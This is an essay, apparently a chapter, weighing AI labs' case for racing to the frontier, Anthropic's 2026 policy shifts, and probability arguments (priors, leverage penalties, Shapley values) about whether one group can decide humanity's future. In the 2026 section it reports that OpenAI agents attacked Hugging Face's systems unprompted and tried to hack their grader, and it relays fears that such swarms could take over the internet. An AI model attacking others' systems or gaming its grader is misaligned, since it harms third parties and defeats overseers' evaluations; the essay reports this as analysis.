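Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic's restraint did not last. In this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. Zarkesh, who joined in 2024 and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team, believes that the founders were sincere and blames their reasoning. If you think your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety that keep it ahead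 become easier to justify. On this view, the more firmly employees believe the fourth premise, the less likely it is to stay true. Zarkesh left partly because of doubts that Anthropic's existence made the world better off, which is what the argument is meant to establish.

Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices, but he accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. He believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, and that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead to keep to its mission. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. If even the best practices are "woefully inadequate", as thezvi thinks, this is a poor trade. Amodei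 himself says that a company can still influence the others from behind, though less powerfully.

Some critics suspect that Anthropic privately relies on a much stronger claim. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead to pause for safety research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to remove the danger. Only one company can be first, so a company with this plan would be close to thinking itself necessary. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for that research. Amodei has denied that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. Outsiders can't tell from the company's conduct alone which account is right, because a company trying to lead by example and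 one trying to win outright would both build the best model they could.

### What defenders reply

Defenders of the companies say that a leading developer can change how the whole industry behaves. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in adopting it. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

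In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its own staff's, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. thezvi calls this an excellent commitment but reports that neither company has fully kept it, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Murgia describes a case from earlier that year that turned out differently. Anthropic opposed the Pentagon's use of AI for certain purposes, including autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and the US government publicly cut ties with it. Within hours OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon, saying it had negotiated its safeguards independently, and Google followed. Rivals copied Anthropic when this helped them recruit and reassure people, but in this case they took the customer it had lost by taking a stand.

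Another reply is that the most useful safety research needs the strongest models. OpenAI reports in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work has come from its most capable systems. Anthropic gives several reasons to expect this. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method behaves as models grow. Finally, if large models prove very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

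These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for them to own the company that builds the models. If outside evaluators really do get the same access as staff, they could do some of this research without adding another competitor. Anthropic answers that research isn't enough, and that somebody has to build an organisation with the experience to put new safety methods into real systems quickly. That argument is strongest if other developers would ignore safety research that outsiders publish. Matuschak had asked whether those developers would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety research.

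The third reply concerns the harm of leaving the lead to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers. The worry about authoritarian powers is a reason for democratic countries to stay ahead of China, but it doesn't establish which of their companies should lead or that several must race each other. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that there are other ways to manage the risk from China.

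### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards must be in place before its models reach given levels of capability. It used to include a pledge to halt or to withhold a model if Anthropic could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance. In 2026 the company pulled back from that pledge. Murgia reports that it cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in promises made by only one company. This reasoning applies the first premise to pausing. If the others will carry on regardless, a careful company that halts alone loses its place and gains the world very little time.

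In September, however, Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it makes AI more capable. Two things had persuaded him. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to, and had tried to hack into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

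He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Alaga and Schuett had already suggested in *Coordinated pausing* that developers should pause together whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In November Amodei asked for laws with "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

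The first premise makes two claims, that powerful AI will arrive and when. Amodei still believes it will arrive, but he now thinks people can change the date. He previously dismissed a pause partly because it was impractical. He also thought, when people called for one in 2023, that developers would have had no good use for the time. The models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

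This belief makes the fifth premise harder to defend. If an extra year is so valuable now, a company does serious harm when its competition brings the critical moment a year closer. Amodei can reply that time lost before 2026 mattered much less, because nobody could have used it well. But that justifies only the racing before 2026, and speeding up does more harm as models become more capable.

Altman, Elon Musk of the AI company xAI and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, all agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. Although Musk supported the proposal, he doubted that research would slow and suggested only that companies could keep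 new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A slower pace is therefore possible in principle, but it depends on governments and rivals at least as much as on any careful company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

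Amodei still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would oppose even that, his case for building AI depends on the benefits and on his confidence that Anthropic can build it safely, rather than on the claim that AI is coming anyway.

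He promises that Anthropic would stop if it lost that confidence. thezvi finds no explanation of why he believes that AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. Anthropic itself gave a reason for doubt in 2023, when it warned that until very powerful systems exist, a world where the problem can't be solved might look just like one where it is easy to solve.

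## How unlikely is it, before any evidence, to be the person or group that matters?

Hardly anyone who has ever lived has noticeably affected whether humanity survives, so anyone's claim to do so is unlikely to be true before we consider their evidence about, for example, asteroids or AI. Philosophers have argued about how much weight this should carry, mostly while discussing the related claim that people alive today can do more to shape the future than almost anyone else who will ever live.

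The philosopher Derek Parfit held such a view. He wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", a dangerous few centuries that humanity will survive if it acts wisely, after which our descendants could spread through the galaxy. People usually give one of two reasons for believing this. One is that we have technologies powerful enough to destroy us, but not yet the wisdom to control them or the colonies on other planets that would let some of us survive. The other, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have made famous, is that the first superintelligent machine, or whoever controls it, will determine the values that govern everything afterwards.

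### Reasoning as a random member of humanity

The Oxford philosopher MacAskill (2020) argued in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that a precise version of Parfit's claim is quite unlikely to be true. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He chose this definition to help altruists decide whether to give now or later. Money that earns 5 per cent a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so something must be special about the present to justify spending it now.

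Under this definition, people's influence is what they could do, whether or not they do it, and it depends on what they know and who they are. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the species' whole future, but had no way of knowing this, would not count as influential. A farmer in the Central African Republic may live at the most important moment in history and still have no access to the opportunities that make it important. MacAskill therefore compares people at particular times rather than whole periods. He asks whether we are among, say, the million most influential people who will ever live, supposing that humanity settles the stars.

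To set the prior, he reasons as if he were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live, a rule Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. If all you know about yourself is that you live in Scotland, the chance that you are one of its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. The same method gives a tiny prior for being one of the most influential people ever, because there may be so many people to come. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even a billion people per century would add up to ten thousand trillion. If humanity settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there would be about a trillion trillion people. A random person would then have a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would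 be one in a hundred million.

### How much evidence would it take?

People often rightly come to believe very improbable things, so a tiny prior is not enough to reject a claim. The prior determines how much evidence we need, which we can conveniently measure in bits. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 2 is one bit and doubles the odds of the claim, and each further bit doubles them again.

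Suppose you have a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so each head doubles the odds that yours has two heads, which is one bit of evidence. Ten heads in a row give ten bits, which multiply the odds by 1,024. If only one coin in 8 billion has two heads, you need about 33 heads in a row before yours is as likely as not to be two-headed, because 33 doublings multiply the odds by about 8.6 billion. The chance of picking a particular person at random from everyone alive is also one in 8 billion, so it takes about 33 bits to single out one person on Earth.

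That isn't a lot of evidence. When you watch someone deal a shuffled pack of cards face up, you become confident of an order that had a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68. That takes more than 226 bits of evidence, and you get them in under a minute.

MacAskill uses the card example himself, but he thinks that believing we have a special position is more like dealing a pack that comes out in perfect order, suit by suit. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but the order would be far more probable if nobody had shuffled the pack. He calls such results "fishy". When an argument leads people to conclude that they occupy a unique place in history, he thinks it much more likely that they have reasoned badly than that they are right. His conclusion would apply even if nobody disagreed with them, so it doesn't depend on deferring to others.

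He gives two reasons to suspect bias. We see the events of our own time much more easily than those of the future. And people who, like him, want the world to do more about extinction would be glad if others believed the risk was high, so they may overstate it without noticing. He also quotes Li Si, a statesman in ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The ruler did unify China, but his dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

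Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires a likelihood ratio of about 10 million, or 23 bits. By a common convention, a ratio of 100, which is less than seven bits, counts as "decisive". MacAskill points out that a randomised trial that only just reaches statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, or less than two bits. He sees no good reason to give informal arguments about the future much more weight than such a trial.

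*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), an earlier version of the argument, estimates the strength of the evidence differently. People in many past periods could have thought they were living at the hinge of history, for example during the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars. If even one ordinary century in a hundred produces convincing evidence that it is the hinge, then finding such evidence in our own century has a likelihood ratio of at most 100. MacAskill put the final probability that ours is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he said the figure felt "very made-up".

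The rate of false alarms limits how much any single argument can establish, but independent checks can together establish more. If a newly discovered asteroid is on course to hit Earth, each night's measurements add more bits, and within weeks astronomers may be nearly certain of the impact, however small their prior was. Five independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 each add up to 33 bits, but five arguments from colleagues who have all read one another's work provide far fewer, because a mistake in one is likely to appear in the others.

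### Is the prior really so small?

MacAskill gets his tiny figure by assuming that humanity has a vast future. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Mogensen (2022) replied that this assumption removes the reason people call this century the hinge of history, which is the danger of extinction. If we knew that trillions of people were coming, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Mogensen therefore treats the size of the future population as uncertain.

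When the size of the future population is uncertain, we should work out the chance for each possible size and then average those chances, weighted by how likely each size is. Dividing 1 by the average size gives too low a figure. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a village will have 10 people or 1,000, and you will be a random one of them. Your chance of being the funniest person there is 1 in 10 if the village is small and 1 in 1,000 if it is large, which averages out at about 1 in 20. Nearly all of that chance comes from the small village. Using the average size of 505 would give only 1 in 505.

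If there will be N million people and N is uncertain, the prior for being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, E(1/N), not 1/E(N). Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure, so we would need about 16 bits of evidence to reach even odds instead of about 60.

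Most of that probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. A participant in the discussion of MacAskill's 2019 post noticed the same feature in another proposed prior, and concluded that the chance of having great influence over a long future was still tiny. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because MacAskill's definition of influence includes what people could have done. If humanity dies out this century, anyone who could have prevented it was extremely influential.

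For most decisions, we only need to compare ourselves with some of the people who will ever live. Donors deciding whether to spend or save, for example, only need to know how they compare with people who might inherit the money, perhaps over the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts this but thinks we are still unlikely to be the most influential of those people. If there are 100 billion of them, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000.

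Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, objected to the assumption that every century is equally likely to be decisive. Humanity can go extinct only once, and one set of values can take permanent control of the world only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so earlier centuries are more likely to be the decisive one.

Ord based his own prior on a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If you start with no idea how likely something is, and it then fails to happen in n periods, the rule gives it a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the prior for this century is 1 in 2,002. But Ord prefers to count people rather than years, since many more people live now than in most of those centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which gives a prior of about 5 per cent. He favours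 a variant of the rule that treats very high and very low rates as more likely than moderate ones, which halves the prior to 2.5 per cent.

MacAskill answered that they were discussing different claims. Ord's prior is for a decisive event happening this century, whereas MacAskill's is for our being the most influential people. If the first human had used Laplace's rule to estimate their chance of being the strongest person ever, they would have put it at 50 per cent, even if they knew that billions would follow. Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit cases like that and said he would use it mainly where an event at one time rules out later ones. He objected that MacAskill's prior left almost no chance of extinction in the next century, even after taking account of the evidence.

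But Ord's rule fits the past badly. It implies a chance of only about 1 in 2,000 that humanity would have got this far without a decisive event, and Ord admitted that this counts against it. MacAskill's prior fits no better. One commenter noted that anyone applying its principle would have thought humanity extremely unlikely to reach the Moon within its first million years. Another replied that a prior like Ord's would have led people to expect such things much sooner.

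Both methods look reasonable, but one gives a prior thousands of times larger than the other. Ord argued that people who can't choose between them should mix the two, and his larger figure then dominates. Even if his 5 per cent gets only one-fifth of the weight, the mixed prior is about 1 per cent. Someone replied that 2,000 uneventful centuries are evidence against any prior that made an early event likely, so such a prior should get less weight in the mixture. Ord accepted that this might reduce or eliminate the effect.

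### We already know that we live early

Some of MacAskill's critics think that most of the improbability he points to comes from living early rather than from being influential. On his figures, a trillion trillion people are still to come, while only about 100 billion have lived so far. A random person would have a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion, but we are among them if humanity has such a future. If the most influential people live early, a random early person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the top million. Of the 60 bits that we seemed to need, 43 only establish that we live early, which anyone who believes in the vast future has already accepted.

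There are good reasons to expect early people to be influential. While everyone lives on one planet, a single disaster can kill them all. There are also fewer people to share the influence, and each can communicate almost instantly with nearly anyone else, which will be impossible once humanity spans many stars. MacAskill agrees that these reasons should greatly raise the probability, and he gives the most weight to economic growth. The world economy grows at about 3.5 per cent a year. Even at 2 per cent, after 10,000 years it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy.

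Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series on the blog Cold Takes uses a similar calculation to show that growth this fast can't last, so we already know we live at an unusual time. A decisive technology is also more likely to turn up now, because people are inventing things so quickly. MacAskill replies that this makes the next few thousand years special but doesn't single out our own lifetimes.

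Someone who trusts random sampling could instead conclude that we are not early. In the discussion of MacAskill's 2019 post, one participant listed the possible explanations: we may have been extremely lucky, the future may be short, we may be living in a computer simulation of the past, or early people may have little influence. But anyone who expects trillions of descendants and still rejects our influence as too great a coincidence has already accepted a much greater one, which is that we were born so early.

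### Should we leave the work to our descendants?

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that greater knowledge and better opportunities have made people more influential over time. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium, and regarded slavery as the natural order. They knew nothing about most of the dangers to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them. MacAskill thinks they would have done better to leave us their money than to try to improve the distant future themselves. He says much the same of people in 1920 or 1970, who had never heard of nuclear winter. He expects knowledge and opportunities to keep growing, so we should expect our descendants to be more influential than we are.

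Mogensen points out that this argument makes us the most influential people so far, which is improbable under the self-sampling assumption. It is also odd for influence to grow over time when causes work only forwards, since earlier people could have helped or prevented anything we can achieve. MacAskill avoids the difficulty by not counting investment, in which he includes time spent winning others over to altruism. But he suggests elsewhere that shaping a society's values might count as direct spending, and Mogensen can't find a clear line between investment and direct spending. Even with a clear line, the trend might not favour saving. If the good that people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, history is no reason to prefer either.

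Shulman doubted the trend itself. The first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve far more per person than those who join later. He thought 1960 may well have been a much better time than today for one more altruist to work on reducing these risks. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and others had already discussed the possibility of machines as intelligent as people, and there was hardly any competition. MacAskill had written that an altruist a few decades ago would not have thought of the risk from AI, but conceded that this was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong".

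The inductive argument also assumes that no catastrophe will happen before wiser people are around to prevent it. Someone who expects superintelligent machines within a few years can agree with everything MacAskill says about the growth of knowledge and still think the work can't be left to later generations.

### A penalty for claiming to affect many people

A claim to affect an enormous number of people creates a further problem. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to use magical powers to save a vast number of lives if you hand over five dollars. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if you decide by multiplying the number of lives by the probability that the offer is genuine, the stranger can always persuade you by naming a larger number, unless the probability falls as fast as the number rises.

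The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why it should. If one person's decision determines what happens to N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so the prior for being that person should be about 1 in N. This reduction, called the leverage penalty, applies the reasoning behind self-sampling to power over other people. It removes the advantage of naming a larger number, because a 1 in N chance of saving N lives is worth one life in expectation, whatever N is. How seriously you should take the stranger then depends only on the evidence.

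Outsiders should apply the penalty too, because it is not a form of personal modesty. If a research group tells a donor that it will decide the fate of 8 billion people, the donor can reason that very few of the people who might make such a claim could be right, even though the donor isn't claiming any special position.

A penalty can also be too strong. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) for five dollars. If you think the probability that the stranger can do this is less than one in a googolplex, you should refuse, even after the stranger snaps their fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. You would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence to change your mind, which is more than anyone could absorb in a lifetime. It is absurd to stay certain that the stranger is lying whatever happens.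 You would also have to reject any theory of physics that gave one person power over so many others, however simple or well tested it was.

The problem doesn't arise with the numbers people usually have in mind when discussing humanity's future. Multiplying the odds by ten takes about 3.32 bits of evidence. A person who claims to be uniquely placed to affect 10^50 lives therefore needs about 166 bits (50 × 3.32) to reach even odds, which is less than you get from watching someone deal a shuffled pack of cards.

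| Claim | Prior | Bits needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Being among the million most influential of 100 billion people | 1 in 100,000 | 17 |
| Being one particular person among everyone alive | 1 in 8 billion | 33 |
| Being among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10^18 | 60 |
| Being the one person who can affect 10^50 lives | 1 in 10^50 | 166 |
| Being the one person who can affect a googolplex of lives | 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 |

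It is possible to get 166 bits of evidence, but hard to get them from arguments. If a certain kind of argument wrongly convinces people one time in a hundred, each one can supply at most about seven bits, and it would take 25 independent arguments of that kind to reach 166.

However, a prior of 1 in 10^50 requires extraordinary confidence. MacAskill warns people who believe in their own importance that they may have reasoned badly, but so may anyone who uses the leverage penalty to dismiss them. If there is a one in a million chance that the penalty is the wrong way to set a prior, and the right way gives 1 in a billion, the prior should be at least 1 in 10^15. Yudkowsky had doubts about the penalty but saw no better candidate for a prior than one that penalises both leverage and complexity.

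### From a decisive century to a decisive group

Suppose that MacAskill's critics are right about everything, and that somebody alive today will decide the fate of 10^50 people. Knowing this would supply 133 of the 166 bits needed to pick out one person among 10^50. The other 33 bits are needed to pick out one person among the 8 billion alive today. The debate about the hinge of history supplies none of those, because growth rates, nuclear weapons and the arrival of AI make the century special for everyone alive in it, including the farmer in the Central African Republic.

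MacAskill's 2019 post quotes C. S. Lewis, who imagined one generation that gains mastery over all the others. Even within that generation, Lewis wrote, "the power will be exercised by a minority smaller still". An important century may also give each person less influence if more people are alive to share it. MacAskill thought the twentieth century might have mattered more than the seventeenth, but that an altruist in the seventeenth could have achieved more because the population was about a fifth as large.

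A group can supply some of the missing bits by describing its work. If one person will be decisive and it could be anyone on Earth, the chance that a team of 100 includes that person is 1 in 80 million, and the team needs about 26 bits. If the decisive person must be one of the 10,000 people who work on the problem (an invented figure), the team's chance rises to 1 in 100, and it needs fewer than seven more bits. The other 20 come from facts that anyone can check, such as what the team's members do all day. But those 20 bits depend on the assumption that the decisive person works in that field, when it might be a politician or an engineer in another field.

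This is why multifoliaterose's estimate of Yudkowsky's chances, below one in a billion, looks too low. The world had about 7 billion people at the time. If exactly one of them was going to play a critical role in a successful friendly AI project, a random person's chance was one in 7 billion. The estimate therefore implies that Yudkowsky's career raised his chance less than sevenfold (under three bits of evidence), though he was one of very few people working on the problem. The estimate makes more sense if multifoliaterose thought it extremely unlikely that any such project would succeed.

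Estimating the chance by counting people also assumes that somebody holds the special position. Scotland must have a funniest person, but humanity's survival may not depend on any one group, because humanity might survive or be doomed whatever that group does. Or several groups might be necessary, like the three asteroid teams. If 100 groups are equally likely to be necessary, the chance for each is the expected number of necessary groups divided by 100. If there is a 10 per cent chance that exactly one is necessary, and otherwise none is, each of the 100 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If exactly three are necessary, each has a 3 in 100 chance. Whether a donor should act on a chance of 1 in 1,000 is a separate question.

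In his exchange with Ord, MacAskill listed three things he found extraordinary about the view he was criticising: that almost everything about the future gets decided at one point in time, that this point is roughly now, and that almost nobody has noticed apart from a very small group. Only the third is about the group, and he found stories of extraordinary impact more believable when they rested on caring about something other people ignored than on greater insight. He also thought it a pretty good argument for our influence that very few people today are trying to improve the distant future.

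The Singularity Institute's defenders relied on the same kind of neglect. Shulman pointed out that each person's influence falls as more people take up the cause. Each time the number of comparable groups doubles, any one of them needs one more bit of evidence to show that it is the one that matters.

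## How large is the chance that one project decides the outcome, and how large must it be?

multifoliaterose gave Yudkowsky less than a one in a billion chance of playing a critical role in a successful friendly AI project, a figure that looks too low to anyone who simply counts people. In the discussion of *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, several participants tested it another way, by breaking the event into steps and estimating each one. The answer matters to donors, because a chance of one in a billion and a chance of 1 in 10,000 can lead to opposite decisions.

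### One in a billion

One participant put the chance that anyone would create human-level AI in the not-too-distant future at 80 per cent, but was willing to accept any figure down to 1 per cent. The participant then supposed that ten critical roles would go at random to people about as well qualified as Yudkowsky. If there are N such people, his chance of getting a role is 10/N, and his overall chance, using the 1 per cent figure, is 0.01 × 10/N. This comes to one in a billion only if N is 100 million. But the participant counted 3.3 million people in all computer and mathematical occupations, guessed that one in a hundred of them, or 33,000, had heard of friendly AI, and thought that none had dedicated their lives to it. If those 33,000 people were the candidates, Yudkowsky's chance would be about 3 in a million.

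multifoliaterose replied that the roles would not go out by lottery. In pure mathematics some researchers are many orders of magnitude more productive than others, and multifoliaterose expected the same in friendly AI research. The most talented people are very rare and hardly anyone was thinking about the problem, so the few who were probably didn't include the best. This is a fair objection, but it can't do all the work. To get from 3 in a million down to one in a billion, Yudkowsky would have to be 3,000 times less likely to get a role than the average person who had merely heard of the subject.

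multifoliaterose also complained that the calculation assumed friendly AI would come before the unfriendly kind. This is the better objection. If the safe kind comes first in only one case out of a hundred, Yudkowsky's chance falls to about 3 in 100 million. But that is pessimism about the world, and it would lower the chances of every other project just as much. It gives no reason to think that Yudkowsky overrated himself in particular.

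Another participant multiplied three rough guesses: a 10 per cent chance that AI is easy enough for the world to build within a few decades, a 1 per cent chance that a team of supergeniuses could then build friendly AI first, and a 10 per cent chance that Yudkowsky would succeed in putting such a team together. The product is 1 in 10,000. The participant added that this model should affect your estimate even if you mostly distrust it. If you think there is a 90 per cent chance that one in a billion is right and a 10 per cent chance that 1 in 10,000 is right, your overall probability should be 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-4, or about 1 in 100,000. As in Ord's mixture of priors, nearly all of the result comes from the larger figure.

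multifoliaterose felt that similar remarks could justify nearly anything. There is something in this, since anyone can invent a model with a high answer and ask for a little weight on it. But you should only give a model a weight of 10 per cent if you expect about one in ten models of that quality to be roughly right. Three guesses about ordinary events have a better claim to that than a stranger's story about magic powers. It is also hard to end up at one in a billion honestly. You have to be virtually certain that success requires several very unlikely things, because any model without them will dominate the average.

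The two sides were partly estimating different things. multifoliaterose explained in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (2010) that the figure referred to Yudkowsky's attempt to build a rapidly self-improving friendly AI unilaterally, with a group of a dozen people or fewer. Succeeding that way is much less likely than getting one of ten roles in whatever project succeeds. The figure excluded his networking and advocacy, which might be highly significant. multifoliaterose had suggested that the chance of a crucial contribution might rise to one in a million if Yudkowsky showed that he could attract and work well with collaborators, including leading academics.

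multifoliaterose compared the institute to one founded in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous mathematical problem that nobody solved until the 1990s. Its staff would have had very little chance of playing a decisive part, however able they were, because they would have started too early.

MIRI has since given up on building a friendly AI, but that doesn't show whose estimate was better. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and someone who put it at 1 in a billion would both have expected the attempt to fail.

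### How often is one team decisive?

These estimates mostly concern whether Yudkowsky would succeed. A team that succeeds isn't decisive if another team would have succeeded anyway, and a simple model shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose n teams work independently on a problem, and each has probability p of solving it. A particular team is decisive if it succeeds and the other n − 1 teams all fail. The probability of this is p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is also how much the team adds to the chance that the problem is solved. If each team has a 10 per cent chance of success, a team working alone has a 10 per cent chance of being decisive. With five teams, each team's chance of being decisive falls to 6.6 per cent, and with 20 it falls to 1.4 per cent. The chance that at least one team succeeds rises from 10 per cent with one team to 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with 20.

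The more likely each team is to succeed, the faster the chance that any one of them is decisive falls as teams are added. If each has a 90 per cent chance of success, a team working alone has a 90 per cent chance of being decisive, but one of five has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance. A team's confidence in its own ability is therefore a poor argument that it is necessary if the other teams are equally able.

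The opposite case is a problem with n parts, each of which only one team can solve. Humanity then survives only if all the teams succeed, which has probability p^n. When that happens, every team is decisive, because humanity would not have survived if any one of them had failed.

| Number of teams | Any one success is enough; each team has a 10% chance | Any one success is enough; each team has a 90% chance | All must succeed; each team has a 90% chance |
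|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.00009 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 9 × 10^-20 | 0.12 |

Before counting the other groups working on a danger, we should ask whether they are trying to do the same job or different parts of it. Five groups make each other less necessary if they have rival designs for a safe AI, but not if each supplies an essential part of the same design.

The assumption that teams succeed or fail independently is also doubtful. The problem might be impossible, or it might be easy enough that each team has a 20 per cent chance. If both are equally likely, each team still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the probability that a given team among 20 is decisive falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8^19, or about 0.0014, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure. It falls because, if the problem is solvable, another team will probably solve it too.

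Real researchers also help one another, which neither model allows for. One participant in the 2010 discussion asked whether a chance of one in a billion meant that the world needed a billion researchers as good as Yudkowsky. If only one person in 10,000 has his ability, that would require a population of ten trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people alive. The commenter with the couch answered that chances don't add up like that, because a community of 100,000 such researchers could do things that each of them alone would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing. So the problem could be solvable even if almost any individual's chance of solving it alone is negligible.

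### Sharing out the credit

The counterfactual impacts of several projects can add up to more than their combined impact, as with the three asteroid teams, or to less. If two rockets are each certain to deflect an asteroid, neither has any counterfactual impact, although together they save everyone. This happens because we calculate each project's impact by removing only that project and keeping the others.

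The Shapley value avoids this by sharing out the total exactly. To calculate it, we suppose that the teams join the effort one at a time, credit each with whatever its arrival adds, and average each team's credit over every possible order of arrival. With three necessary teams, only the last to arrive adds anything, because the first two can't save anyone without it. Each team comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit, or about 2.7 billion of the 8 billion lives. With two rockets that can each do the whole job, the first to arrive gets all the credit. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets half.

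A mixed case is closer to real life. One team runs the only telescope, and two others have rockets, either of which would be enough. The telescope team completes the effort in the four of six possible orders where at least one rocket team arrives before it. Each rocket team completes the effort in only one. The telescope team's Shapley value is therefore about 5.3 billion lives and each rocket team's is about 1.3 billion, whereas the telescope team's counterfactual impact is 8 billion lives and each rocket team's is zero.

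A team that is strictly necessary may therefore deserve only a third of the credit. But if nobody else will change their plans, a donor who wants to know what a gift will achieve should still use counterfactual impact. If one rocket is certain to fly and work, paying for the second saves nobody, even though the second rocket's Shapley value is large.

Shapley values are more useful when people can coordinate. Suppose a project saves 100 lives if three donors each give it a million dollars, and none if any of them drops out. Each donor could instead save 50 lives by giving the money elsewhere. A donor who takes the other two gifts for granted will choose the project, because 100 lives is more than 50. If all three reason this way, they save 100 people when they could have saved 150. The Shapley value of each gift to the project is about 33 lives, which is less than 50, so donors who used Shapley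 values would correctly give elsewhere. A group can therefore draw money away from better uses by telling every donor, truthfully, that the whole project depends on their gift.

### The trouble with multiplying steps

Multiplying the probabilities of a necessity claim's premises can give almost any answer. If we give each of the six premises a 50 per cent chance, the product is 1 in 64. At 90 per cent each, it is 53 per cent. A sceptic can lower the answer further by splitting a premise into three and giving each part 50 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

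Multiplying the probabilities of each step is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, which people often forget. If a group is right about a danger that nearly everyone else dismissed, it has shown some skill, so we should raise our estimate of its chance of succeeding. Other assumptions should lower that estimate. A nearer danger, for example, leaves the group less time.

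People also overlook the other ways in which something could happen. An event is conjunctive if it requires all of several things, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. In the discussion of *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, one participant tried to list everything the danger from AI requires and found four things. The participant put the first three at 98 per cent or more, and the fourth was what the Singularity Institute was trying to deal with. On this view, multiplying the probabilities of the first three would barely lower the estimate of the danger.

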